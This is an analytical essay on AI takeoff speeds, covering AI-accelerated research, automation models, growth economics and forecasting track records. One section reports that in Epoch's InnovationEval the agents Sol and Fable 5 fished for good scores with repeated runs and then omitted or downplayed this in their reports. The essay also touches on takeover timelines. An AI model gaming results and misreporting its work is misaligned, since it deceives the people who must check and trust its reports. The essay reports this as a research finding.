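His reason is that the feedback loop has three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Evidence from the past year suggests that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, and it counts against a strict computing bottleneck, under which extra labour would have achieved nothing. But he still thinks computing could plausibly become a bottleneck later. With ten times the labour, research effort increases 3.2 times if labour can always substitute for computing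 and 2.3 times if it can only partly substitute, and METR's range is too wide to show which is right. The two cases diverge widely only with much more labour than any company has yet had.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's reasons are redacted. Davidson considers this finding to be evidence, though not decisive evidence, against his worry that some discoveries require larger training runs.

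He also points out that the acceleration matters even if AI played little part in it. If a better training method caused most of it, the same research effort produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the link from effort to better AI.

### What AI can discover alone

METR's estimate concerns people who work with AI, whereas Epoch AI tested AI agents working without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which AI agents have to invent a machine-learning method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

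The human-made method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on. The models had no internet access, and the human researchers' paper was not in their training data.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human researchers' gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

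Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described one set of repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A company that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, which would offset some of the labour the agents save.

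Newer models had probably seen the paper but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 failed to match the original even when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. The agents therefore have trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

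InnovationEval covers only one discovery so far. The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human projects with the same budget would probably fail to match it. A fairer standard would be the average result of human teams starting from the same baseline, which Epoch did not measure.

The test is consistent with METR's findings. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Researchers could become ten times as productive even if AI isn't inventive. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and people spend all their time on the remaining tenth, each person can complete ten times as many projects. That tenth may well include choosing which ideas to pursue and noticing when a result is too good to be true.

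The growth equation, however, assumes that AI supplies all of the research labour. Until AI can do the last tenth of the work, research effort depends on the number of people available to do it, and R does not rise in proportion to A. InnovationEval suggests that this was still the case in October 2026. Owen and Bye add that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

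### A rising rate in the log-normal model

With a spread of three orders of magnitude and a rate of progress, g, of half an order of magnitude a year, the share of jobs AI can do takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If AI's help with research doubles g once, to one order of magnitude a year, the rise takes about 8 years. If g keeps doubling every year, it takes about 3.5 years.

| Years after AI can do 10% of jobs | Share if g stays at 0.5 | Share if g is 1 throughout | Share if g starts at 0.5 and doubles every year |
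|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 22% | 39% | 66% |
| 4 | 27% | 52% | 99% |

After a single doubling, automation is faster but still fairly steady, as it must be for Hanson's argument to hold. With repeated doublings, even a wide spread of difficulty does little to prevent a sudden rise, and the share climbs by 37 percentage points in the third year alone. For the first two years, though, the last two columns are almost the same.

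METR's findings amount to about one doubling at one company, if a point on the index stands for a fixed number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would shorten the 15-year passage to between 5 and 12 years. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would shorten it to 11 years. A second doubling would be much stronger evidence that AI is driving a continuing acceleration, because a single improvement in training methods could explain the first.

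Even a second doubling might not last. While AI takes over a growing share of research, labour increases both because AI improves and because it does more of the work. The second source of growth ends once AI does all of it. Progress could therefore speed up until research is fully automated and slow down afterwards.

The outcome then depends on a small difference between exponents. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software initially gains half an order of magnitude a year, and β is 0.5. If α·λ is 0.6, the ratio α·λ/β is 1.2 and AI goes from 10% to 90% of jobs in about 7 years. If α·λ is 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and the same change takes about 42 years, although continued growth in hardware would shorten this considerably. Estimates from past research aren't yet good enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.8 from one of 1.2, since counting gains in ability as well as efficiency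 is enough to move the result across the threshold.

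## How quickly capability turns into economic change

Even if AI takes over its own development, the economy may respond slowly. The economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark and suggests that few people in 1970, had they known how cheap computing would become, would have predicted that the American economy would keep growing at 2% a year.

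Slow adoption is part of the explanation. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the United States until 1920. Personal computers took about 30 years to reach half of households.

Fixed costs also slow adoption. A firm that wants a computer to inspect its products may first have to train or adapt a model, which costs about the same for a thousand products as for a million. Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, modelled this for computer vision, using American data from 2023 and assuming that computing prices fall. They project that by 2035 automation will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment. Large firms automate first, and can do so years before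 small firms automate the same task. A general model that could learn a firm's work from a few instructions would remove much of this delay.

### Twenty years of American jobs

In 2015 Hanson wished for a time series on automation and jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used the closest data they could find, 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. They looked for features that predicted which jobs were most automated.

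Pay, employment and two published ratings of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were reported to be. The 25 best features from the O\*NET catalogue of occupations explained about 55%. The strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which is typical of traditional mechanical automation. The best predictors stayed the same over the twenty years, though one would expect them to change if a new technology had begun to automate different kinds of work. The average reported level of automation did not change noticeably either, and jobs that became more automated did not, on average, see changes in pay or employment.

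Scholl and Hanson found no evidence of an automation revolution. They also suggested that workers have "little to fear" if one comes, but this doesn't follow. Small changes in automation may have no visible effect on pay even if large ones do, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for years before they collapse.

The data are also thin, with fewer than two reports per job over two decades. In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson concedes that experts' standards may have drifted. If they came to call jobs "moderately automated" that they once would have called "highly automated", automation could have increased greatly without showing up in the reports. In a May 2025 addition to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he wrote that, according to Scholl, five more years of data changed little. Most of those years came before AI agents could work alone for hours.

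### Automation spreads to neighbouring tasks

Jobs themselves became more suitable for automation between 1999 and 2019, by about a third of a standard deviation. In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson (2019) compares this to settlers moving across a continent. Land is worth clearing when there are neighbours to trade with, so new settlements appear mostly beside old ones. Similarly, a task becomes easier to automate once machines do the tasks around it. For example, if a machine packs boxes, they reach the next worker in a standard shape and at a steady pace, which makes it easier to build a machine that labels them.

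Hanson suggests that much of the growth in automation may come from firms gradually putting existing technology to use. If so, automation could continue for years after technical progress stopped, and a sudden advance might take decades to reach most jobs.

This explanation weakens his earlier inference that tasks vary widely in difficulty, which he drew from the steady pace of displacement. If that pace depends on how quickly automation moves from one task to the next, it is little evidence of how much computing the remaining tasks need. Enough computing could already exist for many of them.

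A reader suggested that one big success might cause automation to accelerate. Hanson agreed that progress would come in larger bursts if the landscape were uneven, as when settlers cross a mountain and find a valley on the other side. AI that copes well with disorder could have this effect, because people would need to standardise less of the surrounding work before using a system that understands rambling emails and badly completed forms.

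### Why unfinished tasks limit output

Even instant adoption might change the economy little if AI could do only part of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, proposing that the limit on growth may be whatever is essential and hard to improve. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of the American economy around these "weak links".

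A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and makes a product that requires equal amounts of two tasks. Half the workers do each task until a machine takes over the first at no cost. If the 50 displaced workers leave, output stays the same, because the second task still takes as long as before. If they all move to the second task, output doubles. It can't rise further until someone also speeds up that task, however good the machine becomes.

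Most production is less rigid than this. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written ε here, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, total output in a simple version of the model is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

When ε is below 1, the tasks are complements, and an unlimited supply of some of them still leaves output finite. When ε is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of even one task makes output unlimited. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for a share s of total costs free and unlimited, and everything else stays the same. If ε is below 1, output multiplies by

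(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

| Share of work that becomes free | Gain if ε = 0.3 | Gain if ε = 0.5 | Gain if ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These gains assume that displaced workers do nothing else. When ε is 0.3 and half of the work becomes free, output rises to 2.7 times its original level if those workers move to the other half, instead of 1.35 times.

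Jones and Tonetti set ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which should be upper bounds for ε because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. Davidson's formula, with ρ at −0.5, corresponds to an ε of two-thirds. At that value, making half of all work free would quadruple output even if the displaced workers stayed idle. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects could therefore come from the choice of ε.

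The history of computers supports a low value of ε. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected if ε is below 1. But those computers left most thinking and manual work to people, so their history is a poor guide to AI that can do that work too.

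### How much machines have already taken over

Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines do by querying Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarises sources. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In each period, machines took over roughly a third of the tasks that people still did, a pattern that resembles Korinek and Suh's endless tail.

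These estimates are hard to reconcile with the expert reports that Scholl and Hanson used, in which automation hardly changed after 1999. Either drifting standards or errors in the chatbot's answers could explain the difference.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that American productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Most of the benefit comes from giving more tasks to machines, which have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have.

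### Projections of growth

In a preliminary draft from March 2026, eight months before publication, Jones and Tonetti projected economic growth under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The second projection starts at 4.2%, about twice the usual rate, so it is a thought experiment about a much more dynamic economy.

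The model includes a feedback loop in which automation also helps researchers find new ideas, which lead to more automation. As in the growth equation for AI software, the outcome depends on whether the returns exceed 1. The returns are 2.06 at the computer industry's rates of improvement. In the cautious projection, which uses historical rates, they are 0.95, still close to the threshold. Growth takes many decades to reflect this, however.

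Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI could do all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, without limit and at no cost. With ε at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth, assuming the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all took up the remaining human work and did it equally well, the same formula gives a gain of nearly half. Either gain would be enormous if it came within a year, but it would happen only once, and growth would then slow again.

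Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capability is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable expectation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15%.

AI may cause harm sooner than it raises growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits also make the economy vulnerable, because breaking one of them can be very costly. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do damage without waiting for firms to reorganise.

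### When the last bottleneck goes

The table of gains also shows how the economy could speed up sharply. With ε at 0.3, making half of all work free raises output by about a third, while going from 95% to 99% doubles it. At 100%, human labor no longer limits production, and growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines.

Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if 5% of tasks always need a person, such as looking after a dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Making the other 95% free would multiply output by 3.6, after which growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the fast projection, income becomes infinite before 2060, which is possible only because the model leaves out physical limits. With historical rates of improvement, the paths with and without full automation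 look the same for about 75 years, so decades of steady growth would be poor evidence that some work will always need people.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that ε stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case in a later version of Jones's work. The blogger attributes almost all of this difference to when capable robots arrive, so the two forecasts could share the same equations. Data on past automation can't determine that date. Even cheap, capable robots would still need factories and energy, which the blogger also expects to limit growth.

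Bottlenecks also shift within a single job. In a podcast example from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), if AI writes better questions than the staff, the staff can concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The article predicts that such shifts will continue for longer than most people think, but that the last bottlenecks will eventually disappear. Radiologists are a well-known case. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and that they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. If AI could do the rest of their work too, it would probably lower their pay.

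### Why the automated share is a poor guide

One could try to avoid these complications by measuring how much of the economy AI has already automated and extending the trend. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the forecaster Ege Erdil said that this method, which he associated with Hanson, suggests that full automation will take "centuries". Erdil rejected the method, though he did not expect a sudden takeoff. He expected AI to be able to do literally everything a remote worker can do around 2045.

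Hanson's own log-normal model shows why straight-line extrapolation fails. With a spread of three orders of magnitude and progress of half an order of magnitude a year, the share of jobs computers can do grows by only about 0.1 percentage points a year when it stands at 0.13%. At that rate, computers would take five centuries to be able to do half of all jobs, but in the model they take 18 years. Slow adoption makes the error worse, because the share of jobs that firms have automated lags behind the share that AI could do.

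Erdil prefers to count the major abilities that AI still lacks. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or with every three orders of magnitude of training compute. It had learned to play complex games, use language, and reason. The abilities it still lacks might include working coherently for long periods and combining text with sight and sound. Besiroglu thought that developers could increase training compute by only another three or four orders of magnitude before the cost reached a sizeable share of world output.

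This method allows for abilities that have had no economic effect yet, but its answer depends on how one divides up the list of abilities. Nobody has shown that they are similarly difficult or that the list is complete. The ability to work over long periods has also improved quickly since the interview, at least in software, where METR's time horizon has reached about a week.

### Jobs and revenue in late 2026

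HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. That is low by historical standards, though hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of some 170 million. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than its earlier trend implied. AI may therefore have created more jobs in construction than companies say it has eliminated elsewhere.

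Layoff counts miss people whom companies never hire. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, or about 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study lists AI as a possible cause. AI is unlikely to explain the start of the decline, when the best model could reliably do few tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. Overhiring during the pandemic could have produced the same pattern. AI is a more plausible cause of the later losses, but the total doesn't show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI.

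These employment figures don't measure capability. In the MIT FutureTech survey, models already gave acceptable answers to most of the written tasks, but a company needs more than acceptable answers to replace an employee. Low unemployment could mean that AI can't do the rest of the job, or that firms haven't yet reorganised so that it can. It could also mean that displaced workers have found other, perhaps worse, jobs.

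Revenue is more direct evidence, because customers who keep paying presumably find the systems useful. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu said that $100 billion for OpenAI alone would not much change his mind about how soon AI will automate remote work, but that $500 billion would.

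Revenue can still understate AI's economic effect, since competition may keep prices far below the value to users, as happened with computers. It can also overstate the effect if companies are paying for experiments that they later abandon. The July figure is about 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson thinks AI could add to world output once it can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. If revenue doubled every year, it would reach that amount in between six and seven years, and three-quarters of the increase would come in the last two.

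## Which observations would tell the models apart

Steady progress can at first be mistaken for explosive progress, and vice versa. If Hanson's model is right, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and AI gains half an order of magnitude a year, then AI moves up the bell curve by one standard deviation every six years.

| Year | Share of tasks within reach | Growth over six years | Percentage points gained |
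|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | | |
| 6 | 2.3% | 17 times | 2 |
| 12 | 16% | 7 times | 14 |
| 18 | 50% | 3 times | 34 |

In the model, the share of tasks AI can do grows 17-fold between year 0 and year 6. If that growth continued, AI could do 38% of tasks by year 12 and all of them by year 14. Instead, the share is only 16% in year 12 and takes another six years to reach half. Although the rate of progress never changes, automation seems to speed up when measured in percentage points and to slow down when measured in growth factors.

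Converting each share into its distance from the median, in standard deviations, removes this distortion. Under the log-normal model, the converted values are −3, −2, −1 and 0, which form a straight line. Accelerating progress would bend the line upwards, but so would a cluster of similar tasks. Telling these causes apart would require a separate measure of capability.

A feedback loop is easy to miss for the opposite reason. Suppose people alone would gain 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while AI adds 0.01 at first and more in proportion to its capability:

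g = 0.5 + 0.01 × capability

Capability is 1 at the start.

| Year | Orders of magnitude gained in the year | AI's contribution at the end of the year, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 163% |

Capability becomes infinite five months later. That ending is unrealistic because the equation leaves out diminishing returns, but the first two years show why a takeoff could be hard to detect early from total progress. Total progress hardly differs from an ordinary exponential during that time, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. AI's own contribution, however, more than triples every year from the start.

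*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the *AI 2027* team, favours a measure of this kind. It estimates how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, subtracts 1, and extrapolates how quickly the remainder doubles. A factor of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so a rise from 1.02 to 1.04 doubles AI's contribution, though few programmers would notice it.

### Calling the turn

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) accepts the common objection to steep charts, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but collects cases in which experts predicted the slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters predicted the same for growth in solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would flatten, but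 the next model released was far from their curve.

Some trends flatten. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this because they understood what produced the trend, but nobody understands AI progress that well.

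For a trend that one doesn't understand at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within s more years is

s / (T + s)

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. Epoch AI's data show faster progress since 2024. If that speedup marks the start of the current trend, the trend is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. It could also end by bending upwards, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. Lindy's law is therefore a good argument against confidently predicting a plateau, but it gives no reason to expect steady progress rather than acceleration.

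### What each model predicts

The table compares the three models on five things people could in principle measure. The log-normal column assumes a wide spread and a constant rate of progress.

| Series | Log-normal | Continuous but fast | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on a logarithmic scale | Straight line | Bends upwards over several years | Roughly straight, then a jump or a nearly vertical rise |
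| Share of tasks AI can do | Takes a decade or more to go from 10% to 90% | Takes a few years | Takes days to months |
| Gap between leading and following developers | Small, because advances spread | A few months, but each month is worth more | One developer gets out of reach |
| Sizes of single advances | Mostly small | Mostly small, but more frequent | One worth many years of earlier progress, or a rapid burst of them |
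| World output | Growth changes slowly for decades | Doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Grows at ordinary rates until the takeoff |

The log-normal and sudden models predict much the same capability and output before a takeoff. Another twenty years of straight trend lines would be evidence against a continuous takeoff in those years, but would hardly affect the case for a sudden one later. The log-normal and continuous models make much the same predictions about the gap between developers and the sizes of advances, so evidence that advances are small and spread quickly can't show whether automation will take five years or fifty.

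Researchers need to measure the gap between developers both in months and as a ratio. A developer with a six-month lead is 1.8 times ahead if AI gains half an order of magnitude a year, but more than 300 times ahead if it gains five orders of magnitude a year. A lead that stays the same in months can therefore become overwhelming during a continuous takeoff, even if rivals copy every discovery as quickly as before.

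Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, argues that one project is unlikely to get far ahead because this would take three rare things: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would be both. If each has a one-in-ten chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. If the first two always occur together, it rises to one in a hundred.

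Judging the size of an advance also requires knowing how much computing went into it. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled an analysis of Go programs in which AlphaGo was far above the trend over time but on trend for the computing its developers used. A jump of that kind reflects greater spending, which others can anticipate. A jump without an increase in computing would be much better evidence for the sudden model.

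Economic output separates the models less well than the table suggests, because Hanson also expects very fast growth eventually. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, some time in the next few centuries, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months. If the doubling time fell smoothly from fifteen years to three months over that decade, the economy would complete a four-year doubling about a year before its first one-year doubling began. This would meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, so he and Hanson would disagree mainly about the date.

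Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure that should react sooner than output. It counts how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a very long time to change the physical world. If AI could do all the intellectual work in these fields and progress were still little faster than the old human pace, those people would be right that bottlenecks hold back physical change.

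### What would change their minds

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would most like to see "actual big lumpy, lumpy innovations" that made a large difference to how well a system performs. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers emphasized a system's architecture, though most good systems seemed good because people had put a lot of work into them. He said that an architecture that improves performance by 10% hardly affects when AI arrives, but someone who finds one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly be far ahead.

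The Transformer seems to meet this condition on most estimates of its advantage, though it did not put one company far ahead. Hanson could fairly answer that large advances usually don't, but he would have to give up the claim that architecture matters little.

He also named a break in the data on American jobs, such as a change in which features of a job predict its automation. He had earlier said he would change his mind if citations in machine learning proved unusually unequal. The jobs data would show a takeoff late, since they record what firms have already automated.

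Observations that would change Yudkowsky's mind are harder to find. He and Christiano looked for one in 2021, but Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did list events that he thought more likely under Christiano's model than under his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy, a $10 trillion training run, and average programmers earning $10 million a year. Any of these would be evidence against his view, but their absence would be only weak evidence for it until decades had passed.

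In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance that automation would clearly cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect, because before 2045 Yudkowsky would win only once the end of the world looked too close for four more years of growth.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also wrote beforehand that if AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

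The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, since he gave it twice the probability. It is weaker evidence about whether progress is sudden. Christiano had warned that few people had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields. He had also said that he would change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, as happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from a similar American contest two months earlier. Although the gold medal was a surprise to someone who had last looked in 2021, it was not surprising to someone who had followed the results month by month.

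*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes another test whose condition was stated in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The actual figure was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, and several very large training runs had not produced a very large jump. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

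METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed changed several forecasts at once. The *AI 2027* forecasters all moved to 2027. Lifland and colleagues report that before this change, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no sign of acceleration, but said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. METR's report undermines his observation that progress wasn't accelerating, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop is.

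Some changes in forecasts depend as much on judgement as on data. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, this change alone moves his forecast date for automated coding about six months earlier.

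### Whether anyone would see it coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no event will make it generally acceptable to say that powerful AI is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing.

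Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it. He expects AI to produce evidence, like the smoke, but no shared signal like the alarm. He concludes that people who wait for agreement will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case", a line quoted in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the institute where he works.

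This is a claim about how people respond to evidence, and it could be true of a slow takeoff as well. Whether there would be any evidence beforehand depends on how the takeoff happens. One reader compared the wait for AI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. If AI needs one missing idea, as Byrnes believes, someone could discover it with just as little warning.

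A takeoff through self-improvement should give more warning. In the earlier example, AI's contribution reaches a quarter of people's about 17 months before capability becomes infinite. Developers would see this first, because they have data on their own staff and on unreleased models. The public would have to rely on what developers disclosed, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on this point.

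Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. In 2019 he thought AI was too far off to justify building a research field, but suggested that it might be time to "set up a tracking system", such as a list of the obstacles in each area and whether AI could overcome them yet. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers to name their personal fire alarm in advance. Another added that they should also say how much warning it would give, which matters because even an accurate alarm would be nearly useless if it came only a week before a takeoff.

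### How forecasts have fared

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

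| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
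| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

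These results are strong evidence about the speed of progress but much weaker evidence about whether it was sudden. Todd says many of his errors came from doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last, which led him to forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Extending the new trend would have given better forecasts, so much of this progress was fast but continuous. Todd also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which a constant rate of progress would not explain.

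Todd made another mistake that the log-normal model helps correct. He treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, and he now thinks it is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. On a bell curve, the equivalent rise is between the two, so if a score takes a year to go from 2% to 4%, it would also take a year to go from 10% to about 16%. Todd's new rule is closer than his old one at low scores, but it must fail at high ones because a score of 60% can't double.

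Benchmark scores can rise steeply without a sudden takeoff, as FrontierMath shows. Scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, a pace at which going from 10% to 90% takes about 13 months. A benchmark collects similar problems, so AI can go from solving few of them to solving most of them quickly, even if human work as a whole is spread over many orders of magnitude. The comparison with mathematicians' open problems counts more against Hanson, because Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and AI crossed it within months.

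The correct forecasts of small economic effects don't favour any of the models, since all three predict small effects at this stage. The forecasts are also unlikely to bring the two sides to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when someone pays them to look for agreement, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world changes.

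Christiano's forecast has changed a lot. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI could take over within six to 12 months. This is much faster than people usually expect from his side of the debate, but it doesn't require the break in the trend that he argued against.

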